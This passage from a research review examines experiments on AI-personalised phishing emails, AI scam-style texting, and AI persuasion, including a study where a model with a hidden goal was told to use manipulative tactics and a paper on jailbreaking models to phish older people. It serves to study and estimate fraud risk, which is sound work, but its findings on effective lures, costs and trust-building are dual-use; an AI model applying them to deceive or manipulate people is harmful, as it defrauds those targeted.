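| Lure that fits the workplace | Large effect in the randomised test by Tu and colleagues |
| Age and sex | No significant effect in Bullée and colleagues, Yu and colleagues or Figueiredo and colleagues |
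| Knowledge of scams | Lower among older adults who complied |
| Trust | No significant difference among older adults |
| Recent warning | Promising, but from small or role-play experiments |
| Job role | Vendor figures without group sizes |
| Five main personality traits, cognitive reflection, workload | Not tested in these experiments |
| Compliance with an earlier deception | Not tested with repeated scam calls |

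Of the three studies that found no effect of age, one had only 48 participants, one covered a narrow range of ages, and one used a role-play in which the difference between age groups came close to significance (p = 0.06). They rule out a very large effect but not one of the size found in workplace email studies. CREST describes young employees with only a few years' service as the most vulnerable to phishing emails, but the Twente telephone paper does not report testing whether length of service affects compliance.

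The biggest omission in these experiments is repeat compliance, because each participant faced only one phone scam. In phishing, a person's record of clicking predicts later clicks better than age, gender or job does. In the Chicago study, about 7% of the people who converted reported having been a fraud victim before, compared with 13% of the sceptics, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Self-reports also leave out scams that people did not notice.

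These experiments also don't show whether people who click on phishing emails comply with scam calls. Yu and colleagues emailed 223 of the people they phoned, but only eight clicked the link, too few for a useful comparison. An employer that already sends simulated phishing emails could test this by making simulated scam calls to a random sample of the same staff.

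## Emails personalised by language models

Simulated phishing campaigns usually send everyone the same email because writing a separate one for each employee takes too long, a limit that language models remove. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) used language models to write individual emails to more than 3,000 staff of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, as part of the university's regular phishing exercises.

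The experiment covered 7,741 employees. Software searched the web using each person's email address and found public information about 4,010 of them. One language model condensed the results into a short profile of each person, and another wrote an email to suit it, using an invented sender such as a conference organiser. The researchers read every email before it went out and removed four with unsuitable content.

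A week before the first emails, the university told all staff that a phishing exercise was coming, linked to training material and asked them to delete suspicious messages. The administration and staff council insisted on this notice, which probably lowered all the click rates. The emails went out over two weeks and were exempt from the spam filter.

| Email | Story | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
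|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, AI-written | Mostly conferences, research collaborations and seminars | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, human-written | Similar topics and the same invented senders | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, AI-written | A survey on the university's internal communication | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, human-written | A password reset for the university's file-sharing service | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

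Czybik and colleagues report a click rate of 10.0% for the AI-written personalised emails, which is 330 clicks divided by 3,310 emails sent. They calculated the other three rates from emails delivered, and on that basis this rate is 10.4%.

### Whether personalisation nearly triples clicking

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate (a factor of 2.74), but that figure seems to include personalised emails written by humans. The click rate for all 3,276 personalised emails was 10.8%, which is 2.74 times the 3.9% for all generic emails. For the AI-written personalised emails alone, the factor is 2.6.

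A larger problem is that the two rates come from different kinds of people. Everyone who received a personalised email had some public information online, while 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people with none. But the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people with public information. They sorted everyone with public information into three groups by the length of the profile the model had written.

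| Profile | Generic, human-written | Generic, AI-written | Personalised, AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% (65 of 1,635) | 3.2% (47 of 1,471) | – |
| Short | 3.3% (3 of 91) | 7.6% (7 of 92) | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) |
| Medium | 6.1% (6 of 98) | 7.2% (6 of 83) | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) |
| Long | 5.3% (5 of 94) | 5.6% (5 of 89) | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) |
| Any profile | 4.9% (14 of 283) | 6.8% (18 of 264) | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) |

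Among people with a profile, 5.9% clicked on a generic email and 10.4% on a personalised one. Personalised emails were therefore about 1.8 times as likely to be clicked (95% confidence interval roughly 1.2 to 2.5), a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The factor falls to 1.5 when the personalised emails are compared with only the AI-written generic email, and its interval (0.96 to 2.4) just includes 1. Czybik and colleagues say that the advantage of personalisation is the same whether a person or a model wrote the generic email. Only 264 people with a profile received the AI-written generic email, which is too few to confirm this.

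The topics also differed, with the personalised emails offering professional opportunities and the generic ones asking people to reset a password or fill in a survey. Click rates depend heavily on the lure, so some of the gain at Braunschweig may come from the topics rather than the personalisation. The university's baseline click rate also varies. Two password emails in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% among academic staff and 7.0% among other staff, both higher than the 4.1% for the password email in this experiment.

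Researchers would have to send some people the same conference invitation without the personal details to measure what those details add. The combined effect of the details, story and sender may be more useful for estimating the threat, since an attacker who automates research on targets can tailor all three to each person.

### Public information as a predictor

People with public information clicked on generic emails more often than people without it (5.9% against 3.6%). A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 80. The gap may reflect their jobs, since staff with a public web page probably deal with more strangers. It may also arise partly because people without public information have more unused accounts, since 17% of the generic emails sent to them failed to arrive, compared with 9% for people with public information. Having public information explains only about 0.2%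 of the variance in clicking on generic emails, about as much as age did in the Swiss company study.

More information about people did not make them easier to fool. Those with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of personalised emails, about half the rate for the other two groups. Personalisation barely raised the click rate for this group, since 5.5% of them clicked on a generic email.

Czybik and colleagues attribute this to the models, which they argue paraphrased more and reused fewer concrete details when given more material, making the emails vaguer. The measurements only weakly support this explanation. The median email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a short or medium one. Because 17% of a long profile is more words than 18% of a short one, the emails to people with long profiles probably contained more personal detail in total. By another measure,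 70% of the emails to people with long profiles had little overlap with the profile's main terms, compared with 65% for short profiles and 62% for medium ones. Differences this small seem unlikely to have halved the click rate.

The recipients themselves may explain more of it. People with long profiles are probably more often professors and senior researchers, who regularly receive unsolicited conference invitations and may ignore most of them. That would also explain why people with long profiles were no more cautious than others about the generic emails, which had different subjects. But only 183 of them received a generic email, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

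Better models should fix the problem if the earlier ones wrote poor emails from long profiles. If senior academics are instead tired of conference invitations, better writing may not help much, though a different story might. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by giving the model only part of the profile for a random half of these academics.

The length of a profile is also an imperfect measure of how much information about someone is public, because the software looked at only the first five search results and a model determined the length of each profile.

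### Human writers

The human-written emails at Braunschweig had a success rate of 24.2%, more than twice the 10.4% for the AI-written ones. The 24.2% is imprecise, with an interval of about 17% to 34%, but even the lower end is well above 10.4%. The 100 recipients were chosen at random from the people with public information, so this comparison is fairer than the one between personalised and generic email. However, one senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote all the human-written emails, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing, so the result partly measures that researcher's skill.

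An earlier experiment seemed to show that AI had already caught up with experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people around universities and randomly assigned each to one of four kinds of email. The click rates imply the following counts:

| Email | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
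| Adapted from ordinary spam | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| The same, with human corrections where needed | 14 of 25 | 56% |

With groups this small, the tie between AI and the experts is consistent with either being nearly 30 percentage points better. The experts also had a harder task, because they wrote one well-targeted email for their whole group, offering students a place on a research project, whereas the AI wrote a separate email for each person, using details such as recent papers and collaborators. At Braunschweig, where the human writer also tailored each email, the human's emails were clearly more effective.

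Heiding, Schneier and colleagues had run a similar experiment with 112 volunteers in 2023, described in *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*. Click rates were 19–28% for ordinary phishing emails, 30–44% for emails written by GPT-4, 69–79% for emails that people wrote using a set of expert rules, and 43–81% for GPT-4 with the same rules. The 2024 paper presents its result as a large improvement in AI within a year. However, the gap between human and AI emails narrowed more because the human rate fell, from 69–79% to 54%, than because the AI rate rose. The two experiments also used different volunteers and emails, so neither change is strong evidence about the models.

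### Why volunteers clicked so much more

The 54% click rate in Heiding and colleagues' study is five times the rate for AI-written personalised emails at Braunschweig. Most of that gap probably comes from how they recruited participants. The volunteers had signed up for a study in return for a $5 gift card or donation, given their affiliation and field of work, and been told to expect targeted marketing emails. They had therefore agreed to receive an email about their research interests. In the 2023 experiment, volunteers had also listed their hobbies, the brands they bought and the newsletters they read.

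The university staff in Braunschweig, by contrast, had not volunteered, and their employer had warned them about phishing a week earlier.

The rates for ordinary phishing support this explanation. Even the adapted spam fooled 12% of the volunteers in 2024, roughly three times the rate for generic email at Braunschweig. The adapted spam mentioned a seminar, which suited an audience of students.

Heiding and colleagues suggest that the true rates may be higher than 54%, because only 60 of the 101 volunteers showed any activity after signing up. But they counted anyone who claimed the gift card or clicked on the phishing link as active. Everyone who clicked was therefore active by definition, so a rate calculated from active people alone would be too high.

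The ratio of two emails' success rates may carry over to other settings better than the rates do. In the 2024 experiment, AI-written emails were 4.7 times as successful as the adapted spam, but the uncertainty interval is about 1.5 to 14. The ratio of 1.8 from Braunschweig falls within that interval and is far more precise.

### The cost of a personalised email

The 4,010 personalised emails at Braunschweig cost about $120 to produce, or three cents each. Roughly $100 went on renting a graphics processor for about 50 hours, and the rest on web searches. Elsewhere in the paper, Czybik and colleagues mention a budget of $150 for 3,310 people, which would be 4.5 cents each. Heiding and colleagues paid about four cents per email for commercial models. These figures exclude the work of building the systems, which Heiding and colleagues put at 260 hours for theirs.

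The Braunschweig rates give a rough idea of what an attacker would get from 1,000 people with public information:

| Email | Expected clicks | Cost of research and writing |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 59 | Almost nothing |
| Personalised by AI | 104 | About $30 |
| Personalised by a person | 242 | About 117 hours of skilled work |

The extra 45 clicks from AI personalisation cost about 65 cents each. When personalisation took seven minutes or more per person, it was worthwhile mainly for targets with something valuable to steal. At three cents per person, an attacker has little reason to leave anyone out, so seniority and access predict less well who will receive a personalised email.

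Estimates of how AI affects phishing profits are much less reliable. Heiding and colleagues calculate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable, comparing about $339 an hour for fully automated emails with about $6 for expert-written ones. They assume that 7.9% of clicks lead to a payment, a rate taken from the most successful industry in legitimate online marketing, and they value the attacker's time at Russian wages.

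The calculation also counts 30 minutes of the expert's time for every recipient, although the whole group received the same email. Dividing those 30 minutes among the 24 recipients would raise the expert's profit to about $270 an hour and remove most of AI's advantage. Heiding and colleagues reasonably point out that one email would not suit a large and varied audience, but their experiment did not test such an audience.

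The estimate depends just as much on the volunteers' click rate. With a mid-range assumption about payments, the model gives $95 an hour for automated email, but this would fall to about $11 if the click rate were 10.4% instead of 54%.

### Generic emails written by AI

Several larger experiments used AI to write one email for many people. Czybik and colleagues summarise three of them:

- Weinz and colleagues (2025) tested 36,699 people. Click rates exceeded 30% in some cases, particularly at smaller companies, and AI-written emails sometimes did better than traditional ones.
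- Bethany and colleagues (2025) tested 9,129 people at a university with emails that seemed to come from inside it.
- Sniegowski (2025) tested 23,743 people in a master's thesis on models trained further for the task, and found that their emails often seemed more credible.

According to *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026), the AI-written emails in the study by Bethany and colleagues were as effective as those written by communications professionals.

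The generic emails at Braunschweig fit this pattern. The AI-written survey invitation had a click rate of 3.7%, and the human-written password email had a click rate of 4.1%. The difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 percentage points in favour of the human-written email to 0.9 percentage points in favour of the AI-written one. This is good evidence that these two emails did about equally well, but weaker evidence that people and models write equally well, because the emails used different pretexts.

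Language models that write generic phishing emails as well as humans change little, because an attacker has to write such an email only once. The labour saved is small, and existing click rates from mass campaigns should remain a fair guide.

### How much personal detail helps

Researchers at Brigham Young University in Utah studied more closely which details make a message convincing. They asked people to judge messages instead of sending the messages unannounced, so their figures measure what people said they would do rather than whether they clicked.

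In *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), 25 people each ranked twelve text messages and marked the point above which they would click. GPT-4 had written half of the messages and students the other half, using the same facts about the recipient. Participants would have clicked on 28.0% of the AI-written messages and 21.3% of the student-written ones, but the difference was not significant. The students had only 15 minutes to write up to four messages, so the study doesn't show how GPT-4 compares with expert human writers.

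The message's topic made a larger difference. Participants would have clicked on 38% of messages about their job, 19% of those about a hobby and 17% of those about something they had posted on social media. They correctly guessed whether AI had written a message 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

The estimated probability that the AI-written messages had any advantage, however slight, was 80%. KSL's news report *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* instead said that AI matched or outperformed people in 80% of cases, which is a much stronger claim.

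In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write eight emails for each of 180 working adults in the United States, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing.

| Information given to the model | Would click |
|---|---|
| Workplace | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 36.3% |
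| Also a coworker and a shared project | 43.0% |

Each person judged emails at every level of detail, so differences between people cannot explain the trend. Only the most detailed emails differed clearly from the least detailed, by a factor of 1.35. KSL's claim that people are 2.3 times as likely to click on a message mentioning a coworker seems to come from the odds ratio of 2.29 for the same comparison.

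Among people who would not click, the share who chose to report the email also fell, from 37% at the lowest level to 28% at the highest. If people behave at work as they said they would, detailed emails might therefore deceive more people and prompt fewer reports to the security team.

Personal details made an email more believable only when they were accurate. About a third of the comments on personal relevance described something that made an email less believable. One email told a participant to bring lesson plans, which that person never writes, and another mentioned a team that did not exist. Vague details also raised suspicion, and so did an unexpected channel, such as an email from a colleague who would normally have used a chat program.

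The benefit of personalisation looks fairly modest across these very different methods. The factor was 1.35 in the survey and about 1.8 at Braunschweig, and Sommestad and Karlzén's pooled figure for emails adapted to their audience was 1.5. Each of these effects is much smaller than the difference between a weak lure and a strong one.

### The age of the models

Every one of these experiments used models that were old by late 2026.

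| Experiment | Models that researched or wrote the personalised messages |
|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 |
| Francia and colleagues, text messages | GPT-4 |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4o for research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for writing |
| Francia and colleagues, levels of detail | GPT-4o |
| Czybik and colleagues | Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4, in small versions |

These studies used older or weaker models than their publication dates suggest. The experiment with 101 volunteers appeared in a journal in February 2026 (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*), but it used models from 2024. Czybik and colleagues chose models small enough to run on their own hardware, partly for privacy. The largest had about 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and the one that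 extracted facts from web pages had three billion. These were much weaker than the best models available at the time. In a small trial with consenting volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles than these models did.

The newest of the tested models came out in January 2025. As of December 2026, leading models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, far beyond what the tested models could do. The best models that anyone can download and run privately are only months behind.

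The available evidence on whether newer models write more effective phishing comes from Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training and has compared AI-written emails with those of its own experts since 2023. SecurityWeek's *AI Now Outsmarts Humans in Spear Phishing, Analysis Shows* reports that AI was 31% less effective than the experts in 2023, 10% less effective in 2024 and 24% more effective by March 2025. The article gives no click rates or numbers of recipients. It also describes the change as a 55% improvement, which is the sum of 31 and 24. If the experts' click rate stayed the same, AI's would have risen by about 80%.

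The trend is believable, and it doesn't necessarily conflict with the result at Braunschweig, where a human writer clearly outperformed small language models. But the trend is relative to one company's experts, whose emails may also have changed.

There is no known formula for predicting click rates from a model's general ability. A model that can do a day's programming is not necessarily several times as persuasive in a 100-word email as a weaker one, and many recipients never read the email. Improvement seems most likely where the tested models visibly fell short, for example by getting facts wrong or making poor use of a long profile.

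There is little reason to treat the human writer's 24.2% as an upper bound for better models, as Czybik and colleagues do, because the writer spent only seven minutes on each person. The vacation-policy email in San Diego did better without any personal details, although it went to a different workforce that had not been warned a week earlier. A better model might therefore gain more by choosing a story that suits the workplace than by learning more about each employee.

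## AI that adapts during a conversation

A phishing email can use only what its sender knew beforehand. If it mentions a project the recipient has never heard of, the attempt usually fails. An adaptive attacker changes its approach in response to what the target says or does, so it gets more chances. It can ask questions to learn about the person, answer doubts, build trust, and delay its request until the person seems ready.

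Human scammers already adapt to their victims during a conversation. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations. Most were low-level workers, many of whom were victims of trafficking. In these scams, workers build a friendship or romance by text over weeks, then steer the victim towards a fake investment. They use the first few conversations to learn about the person's job, family, hobbies and investment experience, and they drop people who have little money, rarely reply or keep expressing doubts.

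This filtering makes prediction much less important to the attacker. A scammer who can talk to everyone can wait to see who keeps replying, while an employer who wants to protect vulnerable staff has to identify them in advance, and personal traits are a poor guide.

The cost of labour has limited how many people scammers can talk to. In one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff handled first contact and trust-building. This work consists mostly of scripted text conversations, which a language model could take over. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish, translate and draft messages, but they said trafficked workers were still cheaper than full automation.

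### Opinions, trust and actions

Experiments on persuasive AI measure whether people change their opinion, whether they trust the speaker, or whether they spend money or effort, or give up privacy. Fraud depends on the third outcome, and the first two are unreliable substitutes for it.

*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments that varied a chatbot's emotional language and personality while it asked for charitable donations. The changes affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on giving. In one such experiment, *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), people gave slightly more to pessimistic chatbots than to optimistic ones, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.05).

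People's actions can also differ from their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 UK adults talk to an AI for about seven minutes, either about a real petition or about a neutral topic. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

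The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion of the petition but the worst way to get them to sign it (16.2 points). A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies worked best (23.7 points). The effects on opinion and on signing were hardly correlated across the eight strategies (r = 0.18) or across 15 conditions in the first experiment (r = 0.05).

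Those correlations are weak evidence that opinion and action are unrelated, because eight strategies are too few to rule out a correlation as high as about 0.8. They also compare strategies, not individuals, so they don't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed. But they are a good reason not to assume that the AI that changes the most opinions would also be best at fraud.

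### A week of texting with a person and a language model

The experiment closest to fraud is also by Gressel and colleagues. They told volunteers to expect a week of texting with two people, as part of a study of how relationships form online. One partner was a trained university staff member, and the other was a language model presented as a person. Participants had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each. Both followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks but kept the relationship platonic. On the seventh day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

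Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They rated both partners on standard questionnaires about trust and connection, and the model scored higher overall (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and was not significant for reliability (p = 0.076). The model also persuaded 46% of participants to install its app, while the human partners persuaded 18%.

These percentages represent about ten people and four people. The significance of the difference depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the model's, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03. If nobody installed both, it gives about 0.18. The model also recommended a productivity tool while the human recommended a puzzle game, so some participants may have found the productivity tool more useful.

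The result for trust is more certain, but it may not mean the model is better at manipulation. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model, and several praised it as attentive and a good listener. The human partners did this as part of their regular jobs, after six hours of training. Real scammers have months of practice and work under threat, so they might have done better. Still, unlike a human scammer, a model can give every target that much attention at once.

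Some participants briefly suspected that the model was an AI, but nearly all of them decided it was human. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been a model, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mostly to hindsight.

The experiment required 15 minutes of conversation a day, which removed one of the scammer's main problems, getting a stranger to keep talking. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than sending someone money. Insiders said that senior staff always handle the final request for money, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a 2025 model could build trust as well as an amateur, but it hardly tests whether the model could persuade someone to hand over their savings.

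### Decisions about money, policy and health

For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind's Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants chose between two investment funds, judged a public policy or chose between two food supplements. They then either read cards arguing for one side or discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in one version, and in the other gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive.

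The table shows how many people who initially opposed the promoted option switched to it, and how many of all participants then committed money.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a goal only | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the promoted fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Invested a bonus payment | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Donated to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
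| Switched to the promoted supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Gave up bonus money for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI changed far more minds about investments than the cards did, but its effect on spending was much smaller. Only the increase in investment was statistically significant, so the gap of about three points in donations could be due to chance.

Even the investment result doesn't quite measure compliance with a manipulator's request. The AI argued for one fund, but participants later decided whether to stake their bonus on the mix of funds they had chosen, even if the AI had argued against that mix. They may have invested more because discussing the choice made them more confident in it. Investing was also not a bad bet, since the stake could double, stay the same or fall by half. With an even chance of doubling or halving, the average return would be 25%.

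Telling the model to manipulate made little difference to how many people it persuaded. In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers had asked for them and 8.8% when they had not, but about as many people changed sides in both cases. In the finance and policy tasks, an AI with a hidden goal and no instruction to manipulate did almost as well as one told to manipulate. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, but this does not show that they backfire, because the model may have used them more when people resisted.

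The comparison with the cards also depends on how persuasive the cards were. The health cards presented their arguments as reviews from other users and persuaded more people than the policy or finance cards. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health. The weak health results may therefore reflect the task's design as much as any greater caution about what people put in their bodies.

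### AI-written emails to older volunteers

Research on AI scams aimed at older people has mostly not tested conversations. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent one to three AI-written phishing emails to each of 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Twelve people (11%, 95% confidence interval about 6% to 18%) clicked on a link.

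Most people received several emails, so the rate per email was lower, at 4.5% (12 clicks from 268 emails). That is close to the rate for ordinary phishing among university staff in Braunschweig, although the settings were very different. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. The study had no younger group and no human-written email for comparison, so it cannot show that older people are more vulnerable or that AI made the emails more effective.

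Eight of the 12 successes came from emails written by Meta's models. Heiding and Lermen call those models the most successful at phishing, but the emails also used different stories, which could explain the difference in success.

### What makes a conversation persuasive

Much larger experiments have measured what makes an AI better at changing political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed one of 707 issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, and the effect of a conversation was the average difference between their ratings and those of people who had not had one. Conversations moved opinions by about ten points, compared with about seven for a 200-word message written by AI.

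| Change | Extra effect on opinion |
|---|---|
| Newer rather than older version of GPT-4o | 3.5 points |
| Conversation rather than a written message | 2.9 to 3.6 points |
| Training to pick persuasive replies, open models | 2.3 points |
| The same training, commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
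| Giving the model personal data | 0.4 points |

The researchers believed the two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the difference between them probably comes from the further training developers do after a model has learned from large amounts of text. For the "persuasive replies" rows, a second model scored at least 12 possible replies at each turn by how persuasive they were likely to be and selected the highest-scoring one.

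A conversation takes longer and includes more arguments than a written message, so we can't credit all of its advantage to adaptation. Researchers could isolate the effect of adaptation by showing some people the AI's side of a conversation with someone else, which would contain as much information but would not respond to the reader.

A later experiment, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), suggests that how much an AI says matters a great deal. It compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders. AI moved opinions by about 13 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, professional canvassers by 6.9 and randomly chosen members of the public by 4.7. When the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as the debaters' own, it no longer out-persuaded coached debaters. The limited AI could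 still adapt to each person, but it made only about 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 normally.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied (r = 0.05). In the 2025 experiments, telling the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts made it more persuasive but reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%, which a scammer would have no reason to mind.

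The researchers also tested AI against professional fundraisers. Participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for talking to a fundraiser. This is better evidence than any opinion score of whether AI can persuade people to act at their own expense, but the charity was real and well known, and participants could lose at most £1.

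These effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, its effect on new donations was no longer detectable. This fading matters a lot for an election campaign but less for fraud, where a person may need to be convinced only long enough to make one payment.

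*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared persuasive messages by language models and by people. It found almost no average difference in persuasiveness (*g* = 0.02, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.09), but the results varied greatly between studies. This does not necessarily conflict with the 2026 experiments, which used newer models and let them write far more than their human rivals. The newer experiments are the better guide to how current systems perform in conversation.

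### The disagreement over personal data

The best-known evidence for personalisation in conversation comes from an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which people debated either GPT-4 or another person. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an early version of the work, reports that when GPT-4 knew participants' demographic details, their odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards were 82% higher than in debates between two people. Without those details, the odds were 21% higher, which was not statistically significant. Human debaters given the same kind of details did no better than those without them.

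*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) gives the published figures as 900 participants, 81.2% higher odds and a 64.4% success rate. The two percentages appear to express the same comparison with human debaters, since odds 81.2% higher than even are 1.812 to 1, which is a probability of 64.4%. The success rate does not mean that GPT-4 persuaded 64.4% of people.

The direct effect of personal data is the difference between GPT-4 with it and GPT-4 without it. The early figures imply an odds ratio of about 1.5, but with a p-value of 0.04, the true ratio could be anywhere from just over 1 to about 2.2. Far more precise experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025 tested three ways of personalizing, using people's initial opinions, their reasons and in some cases details such as age and party. None added more than one point. The average gain of 0.43 points is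 about a twentieth of the effect of a typical conversation in those experiments.

Studies may disagree partly because they define personalization differently. Akbulut and colleagues contrast the small effect in the 2025 experiments with Matz and colleagues' (2024) finding that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out that many studies merely frame the same appeal around someone's background. Knowing what someone is worried about this week is much more useful for persuading them than knowing that they are 45 and vote Conservative.

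Personalising a message with the wrong details can make it less persuasive than a generic one. In both studies in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. Correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one of the studies. Workers shown personalised phishing emails also became suspicious of details that didn't fit.

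The low figure for personal data, 0.43 points, measures only what the models in the 2025 experiments gained from extra information about the participant. Even the "non-personalised" models read everything the participant wrote and could respond to it, so the figure does not measure the value of adapting to a person. Extra information may add little if people reveal their main objections as they talk.

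The figure is also probably an underestimate of how much personal data helps a scammer. Participants had agreed to talk to the AI and were paid to do so. A scammer first has to get a reply from someone who has no reason to give one, and knowing the name of a colleague or a current project may help most at that point. This could partly explain why personalisation seemed to help more in the Braunschweig emails. No experiment seems to have followed people from unsolicited contact through to a harmful request and measured how much personal data helped at each stage.

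### Trust built on a record of good advice

Scammers often let victims make a small profit before asking for more. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on why this might work. Participants answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an AI assigned an answer to defend. The AI was always right at first for some people and always wrong for others.

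When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the AI with a good record 67% of the time and the one with a bad record 21%. Without this feedback, the AI's record made no reliable difference to how often they followed it, and an AI that had always been wrong still persuaded people 48% of the time. People seem to have been poor at judging the advice from the conversation alone.

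Feedback protected people in the experiment because it was true. In romance-baiting scams, the criminals control the fake investment platform, so a victim who checks whether the advice was good sees invented profits. The experiment did not test false feedback, but its results suggest that showing victims a false profit early on could be very effective.

Trust in an AI may build quickly. Participants' reliance on the AI tended to start high and fall only when they saw evidence of mistakes. They also followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% against 65%). But they were students and other volunteers answering puzzles, with little to lose from bad advice, so they may have followed it more readily than they would with their own money at stake.

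### Who was more persuadable

The large experiments were designed to compare persuaders, so they provide less evidence about the people being persuaded. Their clearest finding about those people is that the effect of prior opinion depends on the outcome measured. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but the signatures it produced came mostly from people who did.

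For fraud, the signatures are the better comparison. They suggest that an AI may more easily get people to act on something they already want than talk them into something new. Evidence from phishing is consistent with this, since emails that fit the recipient's work and expectations tend to do better. If so, the most useful thing to know about a target may be what they already hope for or expect, which can change from month to month.

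Knowledge also seems to help people resist, as it does with phishing. *Sensed but Not Told* describes a study in which the effect of deceptive AI arguments depended on people's knowledge of the topic, their involvement and their earlier opinion. In the comparison with expert persuaders, AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. This modest difference is in AI's advantage over human persuaders, not in how persuadable each group was. AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups examined.

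Jones and colleagues found that people with a high need for cognition were best at resisting the AI's advice. The repeat clickers in Canham and colleagues' study scored low on the same trait. This is the closest match between the two kinds of research, although the AI study used puzzles. Flattery was the tactic most associated with the AI's success in the puzzle conversations, but the AI might have flattered people who were already agreeing with it, so this does not establish that flattery persuades.

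Romance-baiting workers look for people who are lonely, eager to connect and unsceptical. Their experience deserves some weight, because they test these signs on large numbers of people. But they drop everyone else early, so they never find out how many of those people would have paid. Loneliness made no significant difference in the Chicago phone study, but it may matter more when the scammer offers friendship.

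Differences by location are harder to interpret. Akbulut and colleagues found that people in India differed from those in the UK and the US on most outcomes, and were more likely to commit money in the health and policy tasks. But these comparisons combined people who talked to the AI with people who read cards, so they don't show whether the AI influenced people in one country more than another.

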